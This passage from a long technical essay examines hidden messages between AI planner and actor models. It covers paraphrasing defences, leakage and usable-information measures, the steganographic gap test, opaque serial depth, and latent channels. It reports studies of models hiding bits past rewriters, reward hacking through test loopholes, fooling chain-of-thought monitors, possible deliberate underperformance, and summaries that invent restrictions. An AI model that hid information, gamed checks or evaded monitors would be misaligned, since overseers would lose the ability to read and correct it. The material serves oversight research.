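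Before rewriting, some of the codes carried several bits per answer without a noticeable loss of quality. After rewriting, the codes almost always carried fewer than 2 bits, and only those that damaged quality the most carried more than 1. The shortest answers averaged 748 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is at most about 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which the paper rounds to 3. For comparison, the choice of words in an average mathematics answer from Llama 2, one of the models tested, held about 521 bits.

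The hardest codes to remove were fairly conspicuous ones, such as invented names. Suppose a message hides n bits, and the decoder and the rewriter each notice them with probability q, independently of each other. The bits get through when the decoder notices them and the rewriter doesn't, for an average of

nq(1 − q).

With 30 bits, this is 7.5 bits at q = 0.5 and still 2.7 bits at q = 0.9. A weak rewriter is therefore at a disadvantage when it has to spot something odd. The researchers added a second judge that penalised suspicious answers, which ruled out the most blatant codes. An encoder that checked its answers with this judge and replaced those that failed still got an average of 2 bits through. The final claim of 3 bits per kilobyte assumes both context-aware paraphrasing and a penalty for abnormal text.

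Rewriting reduced the quality score by 8% on AlpacaEval and very little on AQUA-RAT. The AQUA-RAT judge rated how good the reasoning seemed and ignored whether the final answer was right, so that result doesn't show that rewriting preserves correctness. GPT-3.5's context-aware paraphrases kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers. This suggests that a rewriter that sees the task doesn't simply solve it again, which would make the planner superfluous. The paraphrases also did better than new reasoning that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing only GPT-4's final answer.

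The main weakness of the test is its assumption that developers would train the rewriter after the planner was finished. Because of this assumption, the researchers excluded codes that exploited the particular rewriter's mistakes. A planner trained with the rewriter already in place could find those mistakes.

### What three bits per kilobyte allows

A software planner could write a hundred kilobytes of English, roughly 17,000 words, in a long project. At 3 bits per kilobyte, that much text carries 300 hidden bits. A 128-bit encryption key would need about 43 kilobytes.

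Roger and Greenblatt were addressing a different danger, that a model might hide long chains of reasoning in its text. They suggested rewriting the text at many points so that only a few hidden bits could pass from one part to the next, too few for reasoning that needs dozens of bits at each step. But if the actor remembers earlier messages, the hidden bits still add up, as they did with the menu of 500 orders. Starting the actor in a fresh context for each order would prevent this, at least if the actor has nowhere else to keep notes.

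A limit of 2 bits per answer cannot protect a one-bit secret, such as the hidden nationality in the loan task.

Even a better rewriter would have trouble blocking a secret that the planner could repeat. Suppose that after rewriting, the actor can guess a yes-or-no secret correctly 60% of the time from a single message. Each message then carries only about 0.03 bits. But if the planner sends the same secret in 25 messages and the errors are independent, the actor's most frequent guess will be right about 85% of the time. One laundry task involves about that many queries. With 101 messages, the most frequent guess will be right about 98% of the time.

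Rewriting is therefore more useful against schemes that need many hidden bits. Redwood Research makes a similar distinction between rare and frequent misbehaviour. Rewriting might not stop a model that uses hidden reasoning once, for example to copy itself out of the company's computers. It could help against a model that has to think carefully to sabotage one research paper after another, because auditors could compare a sample of cases with and without rewriting.

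### Training with the rewriter in place

A rewriter can affect what the planner learns as well as what the actor reads. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) considers a frozen rewriter that rewords a model's reasoning throughout training. If the reasoning drifts into a private language, the rewriter will fail to interpret it and lose some of the content, so the model's performance will drop. Training therefore favours language that the rewriter can interpret, which pushes the planner towards ordinary English even when its actor could use something else.

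It gives less protection against a code that sits alongside ordinary English. Suppose a plain order earns an average reward of 0.5, and a code raises this to 0.7 whenever it survives rewriting. If the code survives one time in ten, and the order works normally the rest of the time, the average is

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.52.

The advantage has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.02, but reinforcement learning still favours the code. The incentive would reverse only if a scrambled code also damaged the order. If orders with scrambled codes earned a reward of 0.45, for example, the average would be 0.475, and the planner would do better to write plainly. Longer training also gives the planner more chances to find a code that survives more often. Schulz cites an experiment in which two language models trained against a rewriter learned to get hidden information past it.

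Schulz suggests training the planner without the rewriter and adding the rewriter only in deployment, so that the planner can't adapt to it during training. If performance stays the same, the designer has some evidence that the system wasn't relying on a hidden code. If performance drops, the planner may have learned a code that the rewriter breaks. The designer could then retrain the planner with one rewriter and deploy it with another that is as different as possible.

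Schulz also describes a design from Daniel Kokotajlo that extends the Mind and Face arrangement. The planner writes its reasoning, a frozen rewriter produces several paraphrases, and the actor gets the question and one of the paraphrases. Training updates only the planner and the actor. The planner has no information about which paraphrase the actor will get, so a code has to survive in most of them to be reliable.

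There is little direct evidence on rewriters placed between live agents. *Despite Instructions* (2026) found that such a rewriter weakened hidden messaging but did not end it, and that few of the rewrites kept the facts. Anwar and colleagues have used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter to remove hidden codes while keeping the reasoning intact.

### Price, delay and lost content

At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite GPT-4's text added about 5% to the cost, according to Roger and Greenblatt. The delay was a bigger problem. Rewriting added 50% to the time because GPT-3.5 was only about twice as fast as GPT-4. If the laundry planner took one second to write an order, the actor would receive it after 1.5 seconds. A robot can usually wait that long before picking up the next shirt, but not when it has to react quickly to avoid dropping one.

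Costs rise much faster when the rewriter has to work inside a long chain of reasoning. Imagine a model that writes 100 steps of 100 tokens each, or 10,000 tokens in all. If the rewriter rewords the whole text after every step, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes, it has to write

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 505,000 tokens.

The model also has to process the new text after each rewrite, because its cache was computed from the old wording. Rewriting only now and then would take less compute, but the model could reason in a hidden code between rewrites and then state the result in plain words. The rewriter would remove the coded steps but keep the result. A planner that sends separate short orders avoids most of these problems, because the rewriter rewords each order only once.

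Frequent rewriting can also distract the model. In an exploratory experiment from 2025, asking a model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 7%, even though the text inside the blocks was unchanged. So when performance drops after rewriting, the cause may be the unfamiliar layout. A fair test would compare the rewritten text with the original wording, using the same breaks in both.

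Designers who can't afford to rewrite everything can use rewriting as an occasional test. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, compare p, the probability that a model gives its answer after its own reasoning, with p′, the probability after a paraphrase of that reasoning. Their score is

(ln p′ − ln p) / −(ln p′ + ln p).

The score is zero if the paraphrase makes no difference and approaches −1 as p′ approaches zero. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 scores about −0.74, but a fall from 0.999 to 0.99, which would hardly matter in practice, scores −0.82. A single low score is therefore not very informative, and it makes sense to compare a model's scores with its scores from before the suspect training, as Liu and colleagues do.

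Rewriting does damage in tasks where exact wording matters, even if it preserves the general meaning. Roger and Greenblatt mention poetry and editing for clarity as examples. An agent's orders may also contain file names, passwords or quotations, which the rewriter has to copy exactly. A designer could let such strings pass unchanged, but they would then be an obvious place to hide something.

Summarisers for agents with long histories are meant to save space, but like a rewriter they have to preserve content. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) shows how much a separate summariser can lose. It kept the agent the same and changed the model that summarised its history. On 25 software-repair tasks, the agent succeeded 53.3% of the time with its own summaries, 37.3% with those of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 28.0% with those of Gemma-4-12B. The loss was much smaller when summaries were combined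 with another form of compression. The agent then succeeded 68.0% of the time with its own summaries, and 62.7% and 66.7% with those of the other two models.

Training can make even a small summariser fairly good. *SUMONE* (2026) trained a model of about two billion parameters to summarise for larger agents. On DeepSearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, the agents scored 0.52 with their full history, 0.48 with the trained summariser and 0.29 with the same model untrained. On software repair, the scores were 0.63, 0.59 and 0.51. This helps designers who need a weak rewriter that keeps the content, but training a model to lose as little as possible may also teach it to keep details they wanted to remove.

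The length of the summary raises a similar problem. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that the loss from working with a summary can't increase as the summary gets longer, provided longer summaries can include everything in shorter ones. A designer who only wants the agent to succeed would therefore allow more text, but more text also leaves more room for a code.

A rewriter can also add restrictions or permissions that weren't there. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) compared the summaries that agents write for themselves when they run out of context with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the readable summaries contained a restriction that the record didn't support, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. In one example, an agent's summary turned a single rejection into a general rule that the agent needed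 approval. Readers checked only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so the true rates could be higher.

If a laundry robot's rewriter made this kind of mistake, the robot might refuse to touch any shirt because the planner had once instructed it to leave one alone. The planner's original message would look fine, so a person would need the rewritten message, which the actor read, to find the error. The original is worth keeping too, because it may contain true information that the order didn't need and the rewriter left out.

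## Measuring what gets through

A rewriter can fail without anyone noticing, because a paraphrase that still contains a hidden code looks like any other paraphrase. Rounded labels and frozen actors also had weaknesses that only further tests revealed. These cases suggest that a designer should measure how much information crosses a barrier before trusting it. Roger and Greenblatt could estimate the capacity of their codes because they had chosen the hidden bits themselves. An auditor who doesn't know what a planner might be hiding needs a different measure.

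### Information beyond the labels

Concept bottleneck models are the easiest case because their labels have agreed meanings. Let C be the correct hard labels, S the soft labels that the actor receives, and Y the answer it has to give. The leakage is

I(Y;S|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|S,C),

the average number of bits that the soft labels reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the hard ones.

In the odd-or-even test, the correct labels were always "no", so they reveal nothing and the answer is uncertain by one bit. If an actor can answer a two-way question from the soft labels with error rate e, those labels leave at most

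h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of uncertainty. The actor was right 69% of the time, which makes e = 0.31 and h(e) about 0.89. The leakage was therefore at least 0.11 bits per picture. A better actor might have extracted more, so an accuracy figure can prove that information leaked but can't prove that none did.

The formula also counts some information that a designer would want to keep, such as the planner's genuine uncertainty in Lockhart and colleagues' artificial data set. Free text is harder to measure because it has no hard labels. A designer could reduce each order to an action and an object, call that C, and measure what the full message adds, but someone would have to decide whether a word such as "gently" is part of the order or part of the leak.

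### How well the text predicts the action

Anwar and colleagues use a measure that needs no labels in their paper on monitorability. They study a single model that reads a request X, writes reasoning M and produces an output A. A monitor reads the request and the reasoning and tries to predict some property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. With a planner and actor, M would be the planner's message and A the actor's actions.

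Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the request. The paper proves that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;M|X)),

with information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 0.0002 nats, reading the text can add at most 2 percentage points. At 0.02 nats it could add up to 20 points, or nothing.

Since an auditor may not know in advance which property matters, the researchers also consider I(A;M|X), the information that the text gives about the output as a whole. It splits into two parts:

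I(A;M|X) = I(Y;M|X) + I(A;M|X,Y).

A monitor can benefit from the text only if the left side is positive, but that isn't sufficient, because all the information could be in the last term. For example, if the laundry planner's messages determine which shirt the robot washes first but don't affect whether it uses bleach, they carry information about its actions but none about its use of bleach.

An actual monitor does worse than the ideal one because it may predict the output badly from the text, or misjudge the property even when it knows the output. The first error disappears if the monitor is a copy of the model that wrote the text. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that the best monitor for a model trained to write coded reasoning was the model itself. By the same argument, the best reader of a planner's messages would be its own actor, provided the actor answered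 honestly.

To estimate I(A;M|X), the training program samples sixteen attempts at each request. For attempt i, with reasoning mᵢ and output aᵢ, it computes

Îᵢ = ln π(aᵢ|mᵢ,x) − ln[(1/16) Σₖ π(aᵢ|mₖ,x)],

where π is the model's own probability. This compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all sixteen pieces of reasoning. If the probability is 0.8 after its own and 0.05 after each of the others, the average is 0.097 and the estimate is ln(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1 nats. If it is 0.8 after all sixteen, the estimate is zero. On average, the method gives a lower bound on the true information, and it can never show more than ln 16, which is 4 bits.

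### Training on the measure

Anwar and colleagues then added a scaled and capped version of the estimate to the reward. Their main experiments used Qwen models with seven billion parameters on three tasks, each with a loophole. In programming, a model could write code that passed only the two tests it was given. In mathematics, the checker accepted any negative number. The third task was translating theorems into the formal language Lean, and an empty statement could pass because the checker checked only syntax.

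With the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply in mathematics and Lean, although nobody had penalised the reasoning. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then used the loophole. An extra reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse on all three tasks. When the researchers added the information reward as well, cheating disappeared in programming, never appeared in mathematics, and became less common in Lean.

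GPT-5.4-mini also scored the final models' reasoning for coverage, meaning how completely it explained the answer, from 0 to 4.

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility scores stayed above 3.9 in every case, so checking whether people could follow the text would not have revealed the problem. Even coverage was a poor guide in mathematics, where models that had learned to fool the monitor scored 3.27.

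The estimate would have been a better warning there. While the models were learning to fool the monitor, it fell along with the monitor's accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.93 in programming and 0.87 in mathematics, though the two were hardly related in Lean. Once the estimate was part of the reward, the correlations dropped to 0.35 in programming and 0.04 in mathematics. The researchers take this as evidence that the reward kept the text informative under pressure from the monitor. But it may also mean that an auditor learns less from the estimate after a model has trained on it.

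To test whether a model could raise the estimate without explaining itself better, the researchers trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions and told it that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. This increase is about as large as the one from the information reward itself, which had raised the estimate from 0.039 to 0.051, although the paper calls the differences between prompts too small to matter. Repeating the answer is fairly harmless if the reader only wants to know what the actor will do.

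A hidden code would be worse, and the reward doesn't discourage one, because the estimate uses the model's own probabilities and so measures how well the model can read its own text. In another experiment, a small Qwen model earned a reward for solving equations correctly while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. The researchers ran it five times with the information reward. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor. In three, it partly succeeded, for instance by writing mistakes that it ignored when answering. In the last, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't read, and this run had the highest information estimate. The model also did very badly on the equations in that run, so it isn't an example of a successful code, but it does show that the estimate can be highest when the text is least useful to anyone else. Anwar and colleagues suggest computing the probabilities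 with a different model, such as the monitor, but they haven't tested this.

### Information that a reader can use

An encrypted text can have high mutual information with a plan even when an actual reader can't learn anything about the plan from it. Suppose somebody encrypts a plan that holds 1,000 bits of information with a 128-bit key. Anyone who knows the key can recover the plan from the encrypted text, so an outsider who sees the text can't be more uncertain about the plan than about the key. The text and the plan therefore share at least 1,000 − 128 = 872 bits of mutual information. A reader with unlimited computing power could try every key, but an actual reader without the key would learn nothing.

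Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure information relative to what a given class of readers can do. Call the class R. It might contain all the ways of prompting one language model, for example. For each reader d in R, take the average of −log d(Y), where d(Y) is the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. Let H_R(Y|X) be the lowest average that any reader in the class achieves from X, and H_R(Y|X,M) the lowest when the readers also see the message. The usable information in the message is

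I_R(M→Y|X) = H_R(Y|X) − H_R(Y|X,M).

If R contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. If R contains only some readers, an encrypted message may contain no information they can use.

Usable information doesn't satisfy the data processing inequality. Translating or decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but it can make the message usable to a reader that couldn't use it before. A low usable-information value for one reader therefore doesn't guarantee that the next module in the chain will get equally little from the message.

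### Comparing the actor with an outsider

Anwar and colleagues turn this idea into a test for steganography, the practice of hiding information in ordinary-looking text. They look at what different readers can do after reading a message. The usual detection method compares a text with samples that contain no hidden information, but with language models nobody can be sure which samples those are, and some codes leave the statistics of the text unchanged.

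They replace the logarithm with any score u that suits the task, such as accuracy. Let U_R(Y|X) be the best average score that readers in R achieve without the message, and U_R(Y|X,M) the best with it. The gain from the message is

I_R = U_R(Y|X,M) − U_R(Y|X).

The steganographic gap is the actor's gain minus that of an outsider with similar abilities who doesn't know the code:

Δ = I_actor − I_outsider.

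The normalised gap, 1 − I_outsider/I_actor, is the actor's gain minus the outsider's, divided by the actor's gain. When both gains are positive and the actor's is larger, this is the share of the actor's gain that the outsider misses.

The button game shows why the comparison is useful. Without a message, any reader picks the right button half the time. With plain English, the actor and an English-speaking outsider both reach 100%, so each gains 0.5 and the gap is zero. With the swapped code, the actor still gains 0.5, but an outsider who knows only English does best by ignoring the message and so gains nothing. The normalised gap is then 1, even though the message carries one Shannon bit in both cases. An outsider who had watched a few rounds would also know the code, and the gap would disappear, so the result depends on what the auditor has let the outsider learn.

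Suppose an auditor suspects that the laundry planner's orders tell the actor which room the owner is in. The auditor takes a large set of recorded orders and asks both the actor and the outsider where the owner is, with and without each order, giving both the same background information. If the actor can't answer questions, the auditor can score its movements in a simulator, for example by whether it avoids the owner's room. A saved copy of the actor from before it trained with the planner would make a good outsider, because it has similar abilities but hasn't had a chance to learn a private convention. Unlike swapping partners, this test also measures how well each reader does without the order.

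Anwar and colleagues mostly tested the measure on single models that wrote reasoning and then read it back. They consider it straightforward to extend the measure to two separate agents. In one task, a model had to follow a series of coin flips and work out whether the coin ended on heads or tails. The researchers trained one version to reason in plain words, another to use two code words, and a third to use those two plus two more. They then compared the versions as readers.

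| Code words the actor knows | Code words the outsider knows | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |
| Four | Four | About 0 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |

In the second row, the text raised the actor's accuracy by 0.52 and the outsider's by 0.37, so the normalised gap is

1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29.

The outsider thus missed 29% of the benefit, or 15 percentage points of accuracy. The outsider did not know two code words in both the second and the last row, yet the gaps are 0.29 and 0.70. Counting unfamiliar words would not have predicted this difference, so the auditor has to test the outsider.

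A gain of 0.52 is slightly more than should be possible if heads and tails were equally common, because a reader can always score 0.5 by guessing. The formula compares the best possible readers, but the experiment measured how well prompted models performed. The gap therefore looks too large if the auditor fails to get the outsider's best performance, and too small if the actor underperforms.

### Why a gap can mislead

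A weak outsider can produce a negative gap. Suppose that a message raises the actor's accuracy from 60% to 90% and a weaker outsider's from 20% to 60%. The actor gains 30 points and the outsider gains 40, so the gap is −10 points, although the outsider understood much less. Anwar and colleagues saw negative gaps when they encoded little of the text and used a model with 3 billion parameters to audit one with 14 billion. The smaller model had more to gain from the message because it did worse alone, and this offset could hide a real code.

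A more capable outsider isn't always better. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, and outsiders based on GPT-4.1 decoded more of it than those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family share habits that help them read each other's writing, or that GPT-5 has stricter safeguards. They recommend trying several outsiders. Outsiders also did better with more time to think, because they sometimes worked out the code words.

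An unfamiliar writing style can be mistaken for a code. In another test, the researchers planted six kinds of code in summaries of loan applications. The actor always decided correctly, while an outsider could expect to be right about 70% of the time from the financial facts alone. The gap between the actor's accuracy and the outsider's ranged from 27 to 52 points across the six codes. Where the gap was largest, the outsider was right only 48% of the time because the summaries were longer and more cautious than those it had learned from. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, which reduced the gap to about 35 points.

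The gap also depends on the question. When the researchers enciphered the words of mathematical reasoning but not the numbers, an outsider could still work out the answers, so the gap was near zero. But when they asked whether the text contained a remark about being tested, the gap rose sharply as they enciphered more words.

A message can be misleading even when the gap is zero. The researchers repeated the original loan task, in which the planner used a gloomy or cheerful tone to signal the decision. The trained model and an untrained outsider both reached about 88% accuracy, and the outsider gained more from the summary. By this measure, the tone isn't a hidden code, because any capable model can respond to it. But a person who read the summary only for its facts would miss what drove the decision. Although comparing the actor with human readers would be more expensive, it would be a more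 relevant test for a log that people have to rely on.

Anwar and colleagues set out three conditions for using the test:

- The auditor must be able to intercept the message and replay it to different readers.
- The auditor must be able to observe how a reader responds without causing irreversible effects. A robot would need a simulator.
- The hidden information must affect behaviour during the test. If the actor stores a secret and uses it a month later, the gap will be zero.

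They also prove that the gap can be zero when information is hidden, even if every measurement is perfect. In the first proof, the planner splits a secret so that the message carries one half and a fact about the actor's surroundings, which could be simply whether anyone is testing the system, supplies the other. If the auditor leaves that fact out, the actor can't reconstruct the secret and the gap is zero. Including it gives a gap of 1 − γ, where γ is the outsider's best accuracy. If γ were 0.5, the gap would rise from zero to 50 points.

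The second proof shows that for any finite list of questions, some message has a gap of zero on every question in the list and a positive gap on another question. An auditor who asked only about laundry could therefore miss a hidden bank password. The proof relies on a secret unrelated to every question on the list and to the task for which the planner wrote the message. A well-chosen list therefore limits what a planner could hide, but the auditor still has to think of the dangerous questions beforehand. Because the test covers only the listed questions, it also doesn't count harmless hidden information, such as a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote the text.

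An actor that knows about the test could also underperform deliberately. The researchers think this would be harder than in an ordinary test, because the actor would have to do about as well as an outsider whose ability it doesn't know. An actor that ignored its messages would attract attention.

### How much computation happens between texts

Engineers can also try to measure how much a system could work out before it has to write anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as text. Steps that can run in parallel count only once, because a long argument needs steps that build on each other.

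Computing the depth starts with breaking the network into simple operations with at most two inputs. Adding n numbers then takes about log₂(n) steps, since the network can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. The second layer multiplies, adds four products and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output multiplies and adds, which takes 3 more steps, for a total depth of 9.

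For a large model, a program follows every path from one piece of text to the next and counts the steps in the longest one. The count is an upper limit, since there may be a shorter way to compute the same result. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limits range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The limits grow slowly with the length of the text. With T tokens, the smallest model's limit is 4,370 + 8 log₂(T), so doubling the text adds eight steps. In a network that passes its internal state from each token to the next, the longest path can grow in proportion to T.

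The result depends on what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. Redwood Research proposed a stricter rule in September 2026. Text counts only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, uses no new tokens that lack a meaning people can understand, hasn't been modified to treat its tokens as another kind of data, and wasn't trained by backpropagation through the text. A planner and actor trained with Gumbel-softmax would therefore fail the last condition, even if their log looked like ordinary English.

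Redwood also counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step, so its figures aren't comparable with DeepMind's. For a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the depth is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17),

where width is the number of values in the model's internal state for each token, length is the number of tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920.

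If a planner of that depth sends only text to an actor with a depth of 3,000, the depth of the whole system is still 4,920, however many messages they exchange. If the actor reads the planner's activations instead, a chain can run through both models and reach about 7,920. If the actor also sends activations back, every further exchange can lengthen the chain. An engineer can work this out from the design before training starts, so the measure is an easy way to check isolation inside the system. But Redwood leaves out the people and computers that a system deals with through its tools, so a mark on the washing machine's display would presumably not count.

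The measure also doesn't capture what a message means or how much information it contains. Redwood deliberately counts text as interpretable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it. The English and swapped versions of the button game have the same depth, and so do loan summaries with and without a telling tone. A planner could pass a one-bit secret without a long chain of reasoning.

Depth can be misleading even as a measure of hidden reasoning. Redwood attributes the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition, because the figure comes from long chains that involve very little computation. Depth could also stay much the same if a planner and actor that already do long internal reasoning switched from text to activations, even though the switch would remove the text bottleneck.

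Redwood notes that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, and thinks greater depth plausibly contributed. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, the later version of Redwood's proposal, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, either a modest increase in depth can make reasoning much harder to monitor, or much of the change came from something depth doesn't measure.

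## The case for a wider or second channel

Letting the actor read the planner's activations lengthens the chain of computation that nobody can follow, but it may also make the pair faster and more accurate. Many researchers therefore think a strict text bottleneck sacrifices too much speed and accuracy. They argue that a planner computes far more than fits into a sentence, so an actor that gets only the sentence has to guess or recompute the rest. Some would replace the text with the planner's internal numbers, an approach they call latent communication. Others would keep readable labels or text and add a second channel for whatever these leave out.

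Liu argues for latent communication by raising three objections to text. First, text requires computation twice, because the planner has to generate the message one token at a time and the actor then has to process it. Second, choosing a word discards information. Just before the planner writes "shirt", its internal state reflects the other words it might have written and how likely each one was, but none of this is in the written word. Third, language is wordy and ambiguous. Hedging and politeness use up tokens, and the actor has to infer which step a phrase such as "the previous step" refers to.

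Liu doesn't recommend replacing text everywhere. Latent communication tends to work better than text when the two agents are tightly coupled, no user needs to see the message, the models share an internal representation (or can learn one), and delay is a serious problem. Liu's example of tight coupling is a planner that feeds an actor. The laundry robot could meet every condition except the second, since its owner may want to read the orders.

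### Storage is not information used

The second complaint rests partly on Liu's comparison of one token, at about 15 bits, with one hidden state (the activations for a token at one layer), at more than 40,000 bits. A hidden state typically has at least 4,096 numbers. At 32 bits each, 4,096 numbers take up 131,072 bits, so the 40,000 figure, if anything, understates the storage.

But by the data processing inequality, a hidden state can't contain more information about the task than the planner's input does. If the laundry planner faces one of 1,000 equally likely situations, no channel can give the actor more than log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits of information about which one it is, and a short sentence can carry that much. The comparison is also between a whole hidden state and a single token, but the planner can write as many tokens as it needs.

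The actor must also be able to use what it receives. Liu warns that a larger set of internal numbers can make the actor perform worse if the two models arrange their numbers differently.

Concept models give some evidence that a bottleneck's size is a poor guide to how much it leaks. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated the leakage from soft labels. In their synthetic data, models with 50 labels generally had higher estimates than models with 200. The estimates were noisy, and a few were below zero, which is impossible for the true quantity.

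### Measured gains

The reported gains that Liu collects vary widely across methods. One method, which combines a hidden state from the sender with one from the receiver, improved accuracy by up to 27% over text. Another, Interlat, cut delay by a factor of up to 24. Mixture of Thoughts gained much less, beating its comparison method by an average of 0.38% on five familiar benchmarks and 2.92% on three unfamiliar ones. Liu advises against ranking the methods by these figures, because the researchers used different models and hardware and measured delay differently. Publication bias and poorly matched comparisons may also make the field look better than it is.

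Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) compare text and latent messages more directly in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*. They built three systems from small language models and ran each with both kinds of message. In the first, a planner guides an actor that solves the problem. The second adds a model between them to refine the plan. In the third, two experts report to a model that writes the answer. For the latent versions, the researchers trained small networks called links and kept the language models frozen. A link turns the sender's hidden states into soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that enter the receiver where words normally would. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

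| System | Channel | Tokens | Seconds | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and actor | Text | 729 | 2.65 | 51.5 | 33.7 |
| Planner and actor | Latent | 511 | 1.96 | 65.3 | 35.7 |
| Chain of three | Text | 1,042 | 2.30 | 58.3 | 26.6 |
| Chain of three | Latent | 501 | 1.84 | 59.5 | 30.2 |
| Two experts | Text | 1,123 | 8.44 | 80.6 | 34.7 |
| Two experts | Latent | 532 | 3.34 | 76.8 | 43.2 |

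Latent messages saved between 30% and 53% of the tokens and between 20% and 60% of the time, which is good evidence for the first complaint, about efficiency. They were also more accurate in five of the six comparisons, but the links had been trained to make the last model give correct answers, and the text versions had no such training. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from the training rather than from information that text leaves out.

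The savings in time also depend on where the models run. Liu gives a break-even condition for replacing text:

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject,

where S is the size of what the planner sends, B is the speed of the connection, and the other terms are the time saved by avoiding text and the time spent preparing the transfer, converting the numbers and inserting them into the actor. Suppose that avoiding text saves one second, the fixed steps take 0.1 seconds and the planner sends 100 megabytes. Inside one computer that moves 10 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes 0.01 seconds and the robot gains almost the full second. If the planner runs in a data centre and the robot's connection carries 10 megabytes a second, the transfer takes ten seconds, and a written order would arrive much sooner.

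### Sentences and vectors in robots

Robot designers have tried both text and vectors (lists of numbers) as the channel. Hi Robot's planner writes its steps in English, and Embodied Chain-of-Thought has the robot's model write about subtasks, objects and movements before it acts. Other systems, such as ThinkAct and LaRA-VLA, represent the plan as a vector. These four systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their success rates to isolate the effect of the channel.

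*Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by sending commands to one shared actor through several channels. In the paper's own design, a frozen vision-language model reads the camera image and the request, and a small network then draws one plan from the range that would be valid in that situation. In a task with two identical cubes, the plan is three numbers. Another small network converts them into eight soft tokens, which the actor reads along with its current view. Drawing a plan this way takes about 80 times less computation than writing out a chain of reasoning.

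These soft tokens take up far more storage than their information needs. Eight tokens with 2,048 numbers each contain 16,384 numbers, or 524,288 bits at 32 bits per number. But they depend on only three numbers, which fill 96 bits, and the choice between two cubes takes only one bit.

The researchers told the robot to lift one cube or the other and measured the steering range, which is how much opposite commands change which cube it takes. A range of zero means the command makes no difference. They trained the shared actor three times.

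| How the command reached the actor | Steering range in each run | Grasp rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan vector | 0.70, 0.48, 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Cube choice by an Embodied Chain-of-Thought model | −0.05, 0.03, 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Instruction in words | 0.13, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Sentence converted to soft tokens | 0.00, −0.08, 0.00 | 0.06 |

The second row may be only weak evidence against text as a link between planner and actor, even though it looks worst for language. The robot grasped cubes more often than with the plan vector, but which cube it grasped hardly depended on the command. In that version, a frozen language model first turned the command into a choice, which the program then passed to the actor. Cercola and colleagues conclude that this model largely ignored the command. If so, the information was lost before anything reached the actor.

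The third row is the closest to a written order. The words had some effect, since the steering range was clearly above zero in two of the three runs, but the robot seldom grasped anything. With the converted sentences, it grasped so rarely that the researchers consider the steering range uninformative. The plan vector therefore worked better on this actor than any of these versions of language, even though a single word such as "left" or "right" could have carried the necessary bit of information.

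The actor's command of language probably explains part of this result. In a different set of tasks, the researchers replaced the usual instructions with generic ones that didn't name the target. π0, the robot model used in most of their tests, then succeeded in 3 of 300 attempts, while its successor π0.5 succeeded in 140. The researchers attribute this gap to π0's dependence on the exact sentences from its training and to π0.5's broader training. For an actor like π0, improving its English might work better than giving up on text.

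Cercola and colleagues also tested the idea that a plan matters only if the actor can't work out the decision for itself. They measure how redundant the plan is as

R = 1 − H(Y|V)/ln m,

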